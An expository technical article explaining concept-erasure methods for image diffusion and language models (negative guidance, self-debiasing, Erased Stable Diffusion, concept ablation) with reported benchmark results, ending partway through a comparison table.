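# Concept erasure with a model's own predictions, from image diffusion models to language models

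## How a model's own predictions can serve as a target for erasure

Concept erasure means changing a trained generative model to remove a chosen concept from its outputs or its knowledge. The concept can be as narrow as one painter's style or as broad as the knowledge used to make a biological weapon. Retraining the model on filtered data is an alternative, but it takes a lot of computation and does not always work. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, took 150,000 GPU-hours to train on filtered data. On 4,703 test prompts, a detector still found exposed body parts in 417 images from version 2.0, compared with 796 from the earlier version 1.4.

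A less compute-intensive family of methods starts from the finished model. These methods run the model with and without the concept's prompt, combine the two predictions arithmetically, and train a copy of the model to reproduce the result. This result is a self-conditioned target, meaning that it is computed from the model's own predictions under chosen prompts rather than supplied by an outside teacher. Two such methods for image generators, Erased Stable Diffusion and concept ablation, appeared in 2023, and Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) adapted Erased Stable Diffusion to language models in 2024. But a language model builds its output differently from an image generator, and a prompt influences it differently. Which parts of the method still work for text, and which fail? Does an erased concept come back more easily in one kind of model than in the other?

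### How the two kinds of model generate

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise from images. Training mixes an image x with random noise ε to get a noisy image z = αx + σε, where α and σ set the proportions. Given z and the caption c, the network makes a prediction ε(z, c) of the noise, and training reduces the squared error ‖ε(z, c) − ε‖². Generation starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise under the user's prompt, the sampler subtracts a little of it, and these steps repeat, often around 50 times, until an image remains. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed encoding of the image, as Kim and Qi explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025). A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which enter the denoising network through its cross-attention layers.

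The noise prediction also has a statistical meaning. Up to a scale factor it is the gradient of a log-probability:

ε(z, c) ≈ −σ ∇ log p(z|c)

A diffusion model outputs the direction in which a small change would make an image more probable, but not the probability itself. This direction is given by a gradient that statisticians call the score.

A language model gives probabilities more directly than a diffusion model does. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, based on the tokens so far. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens. The prompt is the text that comes first, so it needs no separate input.

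### The classifier inside a generator

Let x be an output, image or text, and c a prompt. Bayes' rule gives

P(c|x) = P(x|c) P(c) / P(x)

and because P(c) is the same for every x,

P(c|x) ∝ P(x|c) / P(x)

The left side is the likelihood that x belongs with c, which is what a classifier computes. Computing the right side requires only a generator that can run both with the prompt (the conditional prediction) and without it (the unconditional prediction). Any such generator therefore contains an implicit classifier for any prompt.

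With text, one can compute this classifier from the language model's probabilities. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024), which introduced ELM, treats a prefix such as "Here is a text about biology" as a class label for the text that follows. Suppose the token "ribosome" has a probability of 1 in 10,000 without that prefix and 1 in 500 with it. The ratio is 20, so the token counts as strong evidence of biology. The word "the" is about equally likely either way, so its ratio is near 1 and it doesn't count as evidence of biology.

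With images the ratio turns into a difference. Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to z removes P(c) altogether:

∇ log p(c|z) = ∇ log p(z|c) − ∇ log p(z) ≈ −(1/σ) [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

So the conditional noise prediction minus the unconditional one indicates, with its sign reversed, how to make the image look more like c.

The derivation assumes exact scores, which real networks do not have. Ho and Salimans (2022), who built a sampling method on this identity in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, point out that the outputs of an unconstrained neural network need not be the gradient of any function, so the difference between two predictions is in general not the gradient of any classifier. Bayes' rule also does not guarantee a good classifier when the generator is imperfect. They justify the method with experiments.

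### Guidance, and guidance in reverse

The method is classifier-free guidance. Dhariwal and Nichol had shown in 2021 that a separate classifier could steer a diffusion model towards a label, but someone had to train that classifier specially on noisy images. Ho and Salimans dropped it. During training they blanked out the label at random, 10 or 20 per cent of the time (50 per cent worked worse), so that one network learned both predictions. During generation they replaced the noise prediction at every step with

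guided ε = ε(z) + s [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

Setting s = 1 gives the ordinary conditional prediction, and a larger s goes beyond it. In terms of probabilities, the formula is meant to approximate P(x) P(c|x)^s, where a larger s gives more weight to the model's implicit classifier, P(c|x).

A little guidance improves the images a lot, while more makes them clearer but less varied. Ho and Salimans tested this on small ImageNet pictures using FID, a measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. FID improved from 1.80 to 1.55 at s = 1.1, then worsened to 26.22 at s = 5. The Inception Score, which is higher for images that a classifier can label with confidence, rose from 54 to 260 at s = 5. For a later model, DiT-XL/2, the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives an FID of 9.62 without guidance and 2.27 at s = 1.5. Gains of this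 size are why DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all use guidance, according to another textbook, *Generative Models* (2026).

The Bayes formula explains well why guidance points where it does, but it predicts poorly where the samples end up. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, showed that neither of the two standard samplers, combined with guidance, produces the distribution that the formula aims at. This is because, as Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues explain in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), reweighting the noisy distributions at each step does not give the same result as reweighting the clean distribution and then adding noise. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, proved for two simple families of data that stronger guidance pushes samples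 towards the edge of what the prompt allows. If the scores contain any error, strong enough guidance pushes samples past that edge.

Reversing the sign gives negative guidance:

guided ε = ε(z) − η [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

Here η is the guidance strength, and generation now moves away from c. The corresponding distribution is P(x) / P(c|x)^η. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this differs from the distribution for "everything except c", which is P(x) (1 − P(c|x)). For two images that almost certainly do not contain the concept, one with P(c|x) = 0.01 and the other with 0.0001, the "everything except c" formula gives nearly equal factors of 0.99 and 0.9999. Negative guidance at η = 1 favours the second image a hundredfold. It also keeps steering generation, often strongly, in regions unrelated to the concept. In a one-dimensional test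 it missed the intended distribution completely, though Koulischer and colleagues caution that this may not carry over to high dimensions.

Their repair multiplies the push by P(c|x) / (1 − P(c|x)), so that it fades when the concept is absent. But according to *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026), this factor becomes extremely sensitive as P(c|x) approaches 1. Also, for a concept described in free text, "not c" is hardly a single coherent class.

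The same distortion can affect tokens. If a token has a probability of one in a million and the concept's prompt makes it ten thousand times less likely, its target probability at η = 1 would rise to about one in a hundred before rescaling, even if the token makes no sense in that position.

### From text to images and back

People used negative guidance to steer finished models, starting with text models, before anyone trained it into weights. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) runs the language model GPT2-XL on each input twice, once alone and once after a line saying that the text contains, for example, a threat. The line is meant to make the unwanted text more likely. If a token becomes more probable after it, the algorithm multiplies that token's original probability by e^(λΔ), where Δ is the original probability minus the probability after the line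 (a negative number) and λ sets the strength. It only rescales the other tokens' probabilities, which avoids the runaway boosts they could get from using the ratio of the two probabilities.

On 1,225 prompts known to provoke toxic text, the average rate of six unwanted attributes, such as threats and profanity, fell from 39.4% to 17.6% at the strongest setting. But the model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary prose. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better, rose from 17.5 to 21.4.

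Schick and colleagues avoided the seemingly simpler approach of asking the model directly for text that is not threatening, because language models of the time handled negation badly. Image models have the same weakness. Koulischer and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion will almost certainly draw a mustache when prompted for a nineteenth-century gentleman without one. Prompting for the unwanted content and then subtracting it avoids the need for negation in the prompt.

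Schick and colleagues also asked the models yes-or-no questions about generated text, to test whether they could recognise what they were supposed to avoid. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance, GPT2-XL reached 72.7% accuracy, and the largest model tested, an 11-billion-parameter T5, reached 87.3%. This limits erasure, because a target that a model computes for itself can hardly be better than the model's grasp of the concept.

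Image researchers took up the idea in 2022. *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (2022) gave diffusion models a NOT operator, P(x) P(x|c₂) / P(x|c₁), which favours prompt c₂ and disfavours prompt c₁. ELM uses the same ratio of two prompts. Later that year, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) cited the self-debiasing work as a precedent in *Safe Latent Diffusion* and built a safety method for Stable Diffusion. At each step they computed three noise predictions: one without a prompt, one with the user's prompt, and one with a list of unwanted content such as violence and nudity. They then subtracted the direction of the unwanted content, but only in the parts of the encoded image where the user's prompt was already leading towards it. In the milder settings they also waited a few steps so that the composition could form first.

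On the 4,703-prompt benchmark released with the method, the strongest setting reduced the share of inappropriate images from 39% to 9%. Ordinary negative prompting, which replaces the empty prompt with the unwanted one, reduced it to 18%. The detectors' false-alarm rate is also roughly 9%, so the true share at the strongest setting may be much lower.

In 2023 Sanchez, Fan and colleagues brought guidance to language models in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*. An image model needs training with blanked-out captions before it can make an unconditional prediction. A language model needs nothing of the kind, because dropping the prompt just leaves it with a shorter text to continue. The guided log-probability of the next token is

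log P(token) + s [log P(token | prompt) − log P(token)]

where both probabilities also depend on the text generated so far. With s = 1.5, the small model LLaMA-7B rose from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, and overtook the 77.9% of the far larger PaLM-540B. As with images, too much did harm. A small code-writing model solved 11.0% of its tasks on the first attempt without guidance, 11.8% at s = 1.1 and 8.6% at s = 2.

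Sanchez and colleagues also allowed a negative prompt in place of the empty one. In a chatbot test, they used the default instructions as the negative prompt and edited instructions as the positive one. At s = 3, human judges found that the guided answers followed the edited instructions better 75% of the time.

The mathematics is simpler in text than in images because the model outputs actual probabilities and no gradient is involved, but it is still not exact. Sampling rescales the probabilities after every token, so whole passages do not strictly follow the reweighted distribution over passages. Very rare tokens are also a problem, because the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be large. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) therefore excludes any token whose probability under the normal prompt is below a low threshold, however strongly the implicit classifier favours it.

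### From a sampling trick to a change in the weights

All these methods act during generation and leave the model's weights unchanged. This may be enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but once the weights are public, anyone can delete the steering code. Schramowski and colleagues add that reversing their guidance would make the model generate mainly inappropriate images.

One way to avoid this problem is distillation, which trains one model, the student, to match the output distribution of another, the teacher. The teacher can be the same model under a different prompt. For example, before ELM, researchers prompted language models to behave more safely and then trained models to behave that way without the prompt. In erasure, the teacher is the frozen original model with its predictions combined by the guidance formula, and the student starts as a copy of the original.

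Matching distributions requires a measure of how far apart they are, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a teacher distribution p and a student distribution q over next tokens it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(token) log [p(token) / q(token)]

which is zero only when the two agree on every token. Training code often uses cross-entropy, −Σ p log q, instead. The two differ only by a term that depends on the teacher alone, and since the teacher is frozen, minimising one minimises the other. For a diffusion model each denoising step is approximately a Gaussian whose centre depends on the noise prediction. The KL divergence between two Gaussians of equal width is proportional to the squared distance between their centres, so the squared error between two noise predictions does the same job for images that KL divergence does for text.

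Training does not have to change all of the student's weights. A low-rank adapter freezes a weight matrix W and adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices, and training updates only B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 4 has about 33,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. ELM uses such adapters on a model's early layers, where they did the least damage to unrelated knowledge.

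Gandikota and colleagues presented Erased Stable Diffusion in 2023 as the first use of this score arithmetic to produce training data, whereas earlier work had applied it only during generation. They cited self-debiasing and Safe Latent Diffusion as forerunners. ELM, which trains a language model towards a ratio of two prompted distributions, draws on Erased Stable Diffusion and on the guidance work of Ho and Salimans and of Sanchez and colleagues. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that a student model that learns from a guided teacher also learns the teacher's distortions. They discuss ordinary image generators, which developers now routinely distil from guided ones, but their argument applies whether the guidance is positive or negative.

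## Erased Stable Diffusion: training a model on its own negative guidance

Earlier methods applied the negative-guidance formula at every step of generation. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) trains Stable Diffusion to reproduce the formula's result, so the trained model steers away from the concept without any extra code. ESD needs only the concept's name, such as "Van Gogh" or "nudity". It needs no existing images, because the model generates its own training images and a frozen copy of the original model supplies the targets.

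### From a distribution to a training target

Gandikota and colleagues begin with the distribution they want the edited model to have:

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c|x)^η

Negative guidance targets this distribution, with both P(x) and the implicit classifier P(c|x) taken from the original model. The more strongly the classifier links an image to c, the more the image's probability falls.

Taking the logarithm and then the gradient removes the unknown constant behind the ∝ sign:

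∇ log P_new(x) = ∇ log P(x) − η ∇ log P(c|x)

Bayes' rule, as before, turns the classifier's gradient into a difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions. Rewriting every gradient as a noise prediction, with x_t for an image at noise level t, gives

target = ε(x_t) − η [ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t)]

The right-hand side is ordinary negative guidance. ESD uses it as something for a second copy of the model to imitate.

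As with guidance during sampling, applying the formula to noisy images does not reproduce P_new(x) exactly. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) largely fixed the same problem in other combinations of diffusion models by adding correction steps at every noise level. ESD keeps the ordinary sampler, so its target points in a sensible direction but does not guarantee samples from P_new(x).

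The equation also differs from the training in that P_new(x) is a distribution over images made without a prompt, while the training fits the student's prediction with the prompt c. This changes what the model does when someone asks for the concept, but the training objective has no term for any other prompt. Whether the erasure reaches synonyms, related concepts or images in which the concept appears unasked depends on how the weight change generalises.

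### One training step

ESD keeps the frozen teacher and the student in memory together. One step runs as follows:

1. The program picks a random stopping point among the sampler's 50 denoising steps. The student starts from pure noise and denoises up to that point under the prompt c. The result, x_t, is a partly denoised picture of the concept.
2. The teacher predicts the noise in x_t twice, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt.
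3. The program combines these two predictions into the target.
4. The student predicts the noise in x_t under the prompt c, and an optimiser adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce the squared error ‖ε_student(x_t, c) − target‖².

Gandikota and colleagues run 1,000 such steps, with one image per step and a learning rate of 0.00001. Half as many steps may be enough. *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), which proposes a competing method, reports that ESD removed nudity quickly within the first 500 steps, but that continuing to 2,000 changed the images little and some explicit content remained.

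The student generates the training images, so they change during training. At first they show the concept, and later they show whatever the student generates in its place. The teacher never changes, so a given noisy image always has the same target.

The same training loop can also erase a single picture. Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* by replacing the student's partly denoised image with a noisy copy of the painting. Van Gogh's general style and other famous paintings hardly changed. When the researchers erased several paintings at once, the model's versions of other memorised artworks also began to change, but images that were not artworks stayed much the same.

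### A worked example with one number

For a standard 512 × 512 pixel image, a noise prediction consists of 16,384 numbers. If the teacher predicts 0.2 for one of them without the prompt and 0.5 with it, the concept adds 0.3. The target is then 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 at η = 1 and 0.2 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.7 at η = 3. At η = 0 the target would be 0.2, and the student would learn to make the same prediction for the concept's name as for an empty prompt.

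These are the student's raw predictions. Most people sample Stable Diffusion with classifier-free guidance, usually at a scale of 7.5, which enlarges the learned shift. If the student's unconditional prediction stays at 0.2, the guided prediction at η = 1 is

0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −2.05

The unedited model would have given 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. In general, if an edited model has learned its target perfectly, then at scale s it behaves like the original model under negative guidance of strength s × η. At the normal scale of s = 7.5, the seemingly mild setting η = 1 gives a strength of 7.5, and η = 3 gives 22.5.

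This assumes that the unconditional prediction stays at 0.2. The same network produces that prediction, and nothing in the loss keeps it fixed. If training lowered it to 0, the guided prediction would be 7.5 × (−0.1) = −0.75, a much weaker push.

At a guidance scale of 1, there is no enlargement. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) reports that ESD at this scale reduced detections of exposed body parts only from 602 to 419 on FLUX.1 Schnell, a newer image model. A weak effect fits the arithmetic, but FLUX also has a different architecture and training method, so the test cannot show that guidance was the reason.

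### ESD-x and ESD-u

Stable Diffusion's denoising network brings in the prompt through cross-attention layers, and many other layers process the image. Gandikota and colleagues examined what these layers contributed to two similar pictures of a car, only one of which had the word "car" in its prompt. The cross-attention layers responded to the car only when the prompt included the word. The self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another, helped form the car in both pictures.

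"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" therefore tests two variants. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, so the erasure depends on the words of the prompt. When the concept is "Van Gogh", his style disappears if a prompt names him, and other painters' styles stay largely intact. This suits artistic styles, since one artist may want their style erased while another wants theirs kept. ESD-u trains all the other layers and removes the concept's look whatever the prompt says. When the concept was "Van Gogh", it also removed traces of his style from pictures in other artists' styles.

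That breadth helps with nudity, because Stable Diffusion often produces nudity from prompts that do not mention it. On the sexual-content prompts of the Safe Latent Diffusion benchmark, a pair of classifiers flagged 35% of the unedited model's images as inappropriate. ESD-x at η = 3 reduced the share to 23%, and ESD-u reduced it to 16% at only η = 1.

ESD-x does more than block a word, though, because the erasure can partly carry over to a name that the training never used. Gandikota and colleagues used it to erase five paraphrases of "Eiffel Tower", such as "Parisian Iron Lady", and then asked for the tower by its usual name. The unedited model drew it in 79 of 100 images, and the edited models drew it in 38 on average, about half as many.

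### Results on artistic styles

Thirteen people evaluated the erasure of styles, giving about 170 ratings each. The styles were those of four modern artists and one manga series that Stable Diffusion was known to imitate. For each rating, a participant saw five real works by an artist and one further image, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it.

| Image shown | Average rating |
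|---|---|
| Real work by the artist | 3.85 |
| Real work by a similar artist | 3.16 |
| Unedited Stable Diffusion | 3.21 |
| Negative prompt with the artist's name | 2.22 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 2.00 |
| ESD-x | 1.12 |

ESD-x scored close to the lowest possible score and far below genuine work by similar artists, so it removed much more than the details that distinguish one artist from similar ones. The comparison with Safe Latent Diffusion is less decisive than it looks, because it used that method's medium setting, and a stronger one might have narrowed the gap.

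The participants also rated images in the styles of artists that had not been erased. These scored 2.92 with ESD-x, 2.50 with Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.44 with negative prompting, compared with 3.21 for the unedited model. ESD-x did the least damage, but still did some. On an automatic measure of visual difference, averaged over ten erased artists, images in other styles also changed, by 0.21, compared with 0.38 for images in the erased style.

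### Results on nudity

The nudity test used one generated image for each of the benchmark's 4,703 prompts. Erasing nudity with ESD-u at η = 1 reduced the number of images with detected exposed body parts from 796 to 134, a drop of 83%. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was retrained on filtered data, produced 417 such images.

ESD's images had fewer exposed body parts than Safe Latent Diffusion's. But on the sexual-content prompts, the pair of classifiers flagged 16% of ESD-u's images, compared with 14% for Safe Latent Diffusion at its medium setting and 6% at its strongest. The paper's abstract describes the two methods as on a par.

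Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, compared the methods on prompts that openly asked for nudity, generating 1,500 images from each model. A detector flagged 88.2% of the unedited model's images, 85.5% with Safe Latent Diffusion and 9.8% with ESD. On the benchmark's sexual-content prompts, which are mostly indirect, the rates were 14.1% for Safe Latent Diffusion and 1.9% for ESD. Steering during generation therefore had almost no effect on explicit requests, while changing the weights remained fairly effective. A later editing method, RECE, lowered the rate for explicit prompts further, to 1.4%. The exact percentages depend heavily on the detector, but the erasure methods ranked in the same order when Zhu scored the same images with two other detectors.

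Erasing "nudity" also had unintended effects, which in this case were welcome. The share of flagged images fell from 40% to 25% on prompts about hate and from 43% to 37% on prompts about violence.

### Results on objects, and the cost of a stronger push

Entire classes of objects were harder to erase cleanly. Gandikota and colleagues took ten easily recognised classes from the ImageNet photo collection and trained ten ESD-u models, each with one class erased. They generated 500 images per class from every model and ran a standard image classifier on them. The table shows the percentage of images that the classifier recognised as the requested object, for four of the classes and on average across all ten.

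| Erased class | Erased class, before | Erased class, after | Other nine, before | Other nine, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.6 | 0.4 | 75.8 | 49.4 |
| Garbage truck | 85.4 | 10.4 | 77.4 | 51.5 |
| Parachute | 98.0 | 23.8 | 76.0 | 65.4 |
| Church | 73.8 | 54.2 | 78.7 | 71.6 |
| Average of all ten | 78.2 | 12.6 | 78.2 | 63.2 |

"Church" was the clearest failure, since the classifier still recognised more than half of the images after erasure. Training had removed the crosses but left the buildings. "Parachute" failed in a similar way, as the canopy lost its ribbed texture but the parachute itself often remained.

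Erasing the French horn removed the target class most completely and did the most harm to the other nine classes, while erasing the church did the least of both. But more complete erasure did not always do more harm. Erasing the golf ball cut its recognition from 97.4% to 5.8%, while the other classes lost only about 10 points.

The guidance strength, η, controls the same trade-off more directly. The paper compares three models with nudity erased at different values of η, and tests every model on 1,000 images of each of the ten object classes. It also measures image quality on everyday captions with FID, where lower is better.

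| Setting | Nudity removed | Loss of object accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | – | 14.50 |
| η = 1 | 83% | 7% | 13.68 |
| η = 3 | 88% | 14% | 17.27 |
| η = 10 | 92% | 34% | not reported |

Raising η from 1 to 10 cuts the remaining nudity from 17% to 8% of the original amount, but does five times as much damage to ordinary objects. Most of the benefit comes with the weakest setting, as one might expect if guidance during sampling already enlarges the shift. FID improves slightly at η = 1, which Gandikota and colleagues suggest may be because the real photographs used for comparison contain no nudity. The improvement therefore doesn't show that erasure makes the model better.

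### Side effects that later tests found

Ten mostly unrelated object classes make an easy test. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) built a harder one in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, combining 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts such as "a small red wooden car". After erasure with ESD, the share of images that correctly showed a concept meant to survive fell from 92% to 54%. Five other erasure methods scored between 53% and 67%. Concepts close to the erased one were affected most. Erasing "blue couch", for instance, left all the tested models unable to draw a blue chair.

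Erasure can also move attributes to the wrong object. When Saha and colleagues erased "bench" and then asked for a wooden bench and a bird, they got a wooden bird. In their tests of this kind, the erased object's attribute appeared on the other object in 35% of images before erasure and 61% after ESD.

The erasure was also often too narrow. Saha and colleagues erased "vehicle" and then prompted the model for specific vehicles, such as a car or a red car. A classifier found a vehicle in 94% of ESD's images, compared with 96% before erasure. Erasing "kitchen" had a larger effect, reducing detections from 95% to 66%. ESD trains on a single prompt, which probably explains why erasing the name of a category can leave its members almost untouched.

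Erasing many concepts adds to the damage. *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2023), which introduces a rival method, compared several methods after erasing 20 concepts. With ESD, images of other concepts also deteriorated and began to look alike, showing little but an empty background.

The target moves the model away from the concept without setting a replacement, unlike concept ablation, which trains the model towards a chosen anchor. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tracked what the model drew for the erased prompt as the edit grew stronger. With ESD, the images were varied, and they drifted towards what the model produces with no prompt, then changed little. Gradient ascent, which directly lowers the probability of the concept's images, more often settled on one consistent substitute. In practice, then, ESD draws something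 close to an unprompted image, not an opposite of the concept, as the negative numbers in the worked example might suggest.

Gandikota and colleagues presented the erasure as permanent. In the abstract of their 2023 paper, they claim that nobody can circumvent it, even with access to the model's weights, but in the main text they say only that doing so is not easy. Later tests refuted the claim. Some of these were by Lu and colleagues, who included two of ESD's creators, Rohit Gandikota and David Bau.

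## Concept ablation: replacing a concept with an anchor

Erased Stable Diffusion pushes a model away from a concept without choosing what replaces it. Working at the same time, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) introduced concept ablation in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. In their method, the user chooses the replacement by naming an anchor concept that is broader than the erased one or similar to it. After ablation, a prompt for Grumpy Cat, an internet celebrity with a permanent scowl, produces an ordinary cat. A prompt for olive trees in the style of Van Gogh produces an ordinary painting of olive trees.

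### From a KL divergence to a difference between noise predictions

Let c be a prompt that contains the concept, such as "photo of a Grumpy Cat", and let a be the matching anchor prompt, "photo of a cat". Generation runs through a sequence of images, from pure noise x_T to the finished x_0. The aim is for the student's sequences under c to have the same distribution as the original model's sequences under a. With p for the original model and q for the student, training should therefore minimise

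KL( p(x_0 … x_T | a) ‖ q(x_0 … x_T | c) )

The probability of a sequence is the probability of its starting noise times the probabilities of all its denoising steps. The starting noise has the same distribution in both models, so it cancels. The logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum, with one KL divergence per step:

Σ_t E[ KL( p(x_{t−1} | x_t, a) ‖ q(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ) ]

Here E averages over the noisy images x_t that the original model produces under the anchor prompt. Since each step is a Gaussian of fixed width, its KL divergence again reduces to the squared difference between two noise predictions:

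E[ w_t ‖ε(x_t, a) − ε_student(x_t, c)‖² ]

where w_t sets how much each noise level counts.

Concept ablation has a better-defined target than ESD, whose target the sampler only approximates. The target is what the original model already generates for "cat", so a student that matched every one of the original's predictions for "cat" would generate exactly the same output.

The two targets also behave differently under classifier-free guidance. In the worked example for ESD, the original model predicted 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the concept's name, and guidance at a scale of 7.5 pushed the edited model's prediction to −2.05. If the original model predicts 0.4 for the anchor "cat", the ablation target is also 0.4. As long as the unconditional prediction stays at 0.2, guidance changes this to 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.7, which is the original model's guided prediction for "cat", so guidance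 does not exaggerate the edit. An empty prompt as the anchor would give the same target as ESD at η = 0.

### Training without a second network

Minimising this loss exactly would require running the original model's sampler to obtain each x_t, and keeping two large networks in memory. Kumari and colleagues avoid both. They generate the anchor images in advance and make x_t by adding random noise to a finished image. They also do without the frozen teacher, and take the target from the student itself under the anchor prompt:

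‖stopgrad[ε_student(x_t, a)] − ε_student(x_t, c)‖²

"Stopgrad" (stop-gradient) means the optimiser treats the first prediction as a constant. Otherwise, training could also lower the loss by making ordinary cats look like Grumpy Cat.

The shortcut relies on the student's predictions for "cat" staying close to the original model's. They may drift, especially because the name "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat". A regularisation loss helps prevent this. It is the ordinary diffusion training loss on the anchor images with their own prompts, ‖ε − ε_student(x_t, a)‖², where ε is the noise added to the image.

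The method described so far is the model-based variant. A noise-based variant instead pairs the prompt "photo of a Grumpy Cat" with an image of an ordinary cat and applies the usual training loss, ‖ε − ε_student(x_t, c)‖².

The model-based variant learned faster, needing about 100 training steps compared with 200 for the noise-based variant. Raising the noise-based variant's learning rate to speed it up caused visible artefacts. The model-based variant also preserved related concepts as well or better, and it gave better pictures when the targets were the film characters Nemo and R2D2. *Unmasking the Veil* (Garg and Tiwari, 2024) reproduced the comparison for Grumpy Cat and Van Gogh and also found the model-based variant better.

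One mathematical explanation is that the model-based variant has a much steadier training target. Many combinations of picture and noise could have produced a given noisy image, and an ideal denoiser predicts the average noise over all of them. The noise-based variant trains on single random draws scattered around that average, while the model-based variant trains on the model's own estimate of it. Both variants eventually reach similar results.

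### The training data

Kumari and colleagues needed no real pictures of a concept to ablate it. For Grumpy Cat, they had ChatGPT write 200 prompts containing the word "cat" and generated 1,000 images from them with the original model. They replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in each prompt to make the target prompts. For styles, they collected 200 captions similar to "painting" and added phrases such as "in the style of Van Gogh".

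Training on only 200 images harmed related concepts slightly more, while 10,000 images brought no improvement over 1,000. Making the 1,000 images from only 10 or 50 prompts slowed training. In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report that varied prompts also help other erasure methods that normally train on a bare name, making erasure more thorough with less damage to other concepts. For example, they pair "Barack Obama waving" with "a man waving". They argue that a name in context overlaps less with neighbouring concepts than the name alone.

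### Results on 16 tasks

Kumari and colleagues tested 16 ablations on Stable Diffusion. Four replaced a specific character or animal: Grumpy Cat with "cat", Snoopy with "dog", Nemo with "fish" and R2D2 with "robot". Four replaced the styles of Van Gogh, Salvador Dalí, Claude Monet and the digital artist Greg Rutkowski with a generic painting style. The other eight targeted memorised images, which are training images that the model reproduces almost exactly when given certain captions.

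For the characters and styles, the main measure was CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. Scores for the erased concepts fell, while those for related concepts, such as other cat breeds, mostly held up. On everyday captions, FID worsened only from 16.35 to an average of 16.99. But CLIP scores are an imprecise measure of erasure because they compare the whole image with the whole caption. When Garg and Tiwari ablated the Starbucks logo, it disappeared completely from the pictures, but the score did not fall drastically.

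Memorised images have no obvious broader category, so the anchors were paraphrases of the original caption. Many paraphrases still produced the memorised image, so Kumari and colleagues treated the three that did so most often as further targets, kept the ten that did so least often as anchors, and filtered any remaining copies out of the training images. The average share of near-copies fell from 60.1% to 0.3%. For a caption about a trailer for the game *The Long Dark*, it fell from 100% to 0%.

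The baseline in these experiments was loss maximisation, which trains the model to predict the noise badly on pictures of the concept. It doesn't specify what the model should generate instead, and with longer training the generated pictures turned to noise. It also damaged related concepts more than concept ablation did. For example, ablating R2D2 with loss maximisation changed BB8, another *Star Wars* robot, more.

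Training only the text embeddings preserved related concepts slightly better than training the cross-attention layers, but a small spelling mistake in the prompt was enough to bring the concept back. This is probably because a misspelt name breaks into tokens whose embeddings the training never changed. Training the cross-attention layers kept the concept erased despite such mistakes. For memorised images, training the whole denoising network worked best.

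Indirect prompts sometimes brought back an ablated concept. After ablation of Van Gogh's style, asking for the "starry night painting" still produced it, although ablating that phrase as well solved the problem. Garg and Tiwari could not bring R2D2 back with a detailed description of a white and blue droid, but a vague sentence about volatile cryptocurrency investments recovered a memorised bitcoin image.

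The *Starry Night* failure may come from the direction of the KL divergence. The standard loss trains the student on noisy pictures of the anchor, none of which look like a Van Gogh. Kumari and colleagues also tried an approximation to the reverse divergence, which trains on pictures of the erased concept, as ESD does at first. This version removed famous paintings without an extra step and did slightly better on styles but worse on characters.

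### Repelling and replacing compared

Three later papers compared ESD and concept ablation. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) erased five object classes at once and, separately, nudity. *Erase but Preserve* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) erased 80 cartoon characters, using the ESD-u variant of ESD. *CoreUnlearn* (Zhao, Zhang and Yin, 2026) erased single objects, with and without an extra loss term that keeps the predictions for an empty prompt unchanged. All figures in the table are percentages of images.

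| Test | Unedited | ESD | Concept ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five objects: erased objects recognised | 78.0 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Five objects: other objects recognised | 78.0 | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| Nudity: exposed body parts detected | – | 2.4 | 9.3 |
| Cartoon characters: erased character recognised | 66.9 | 36.0 | 6.0 |
| Single object: erased object recognised | 90.5 | 9.2 | 12.4 |
| Single object: other objects recognised | 90.5 | 81.4 | 75.7 |
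| Single object, extra term: erased object recognised | 90.5 | 15.2 | 7.2 |
| Single object, extra term: other objects recognised | 90.5 | 83.8 | 82.9 |

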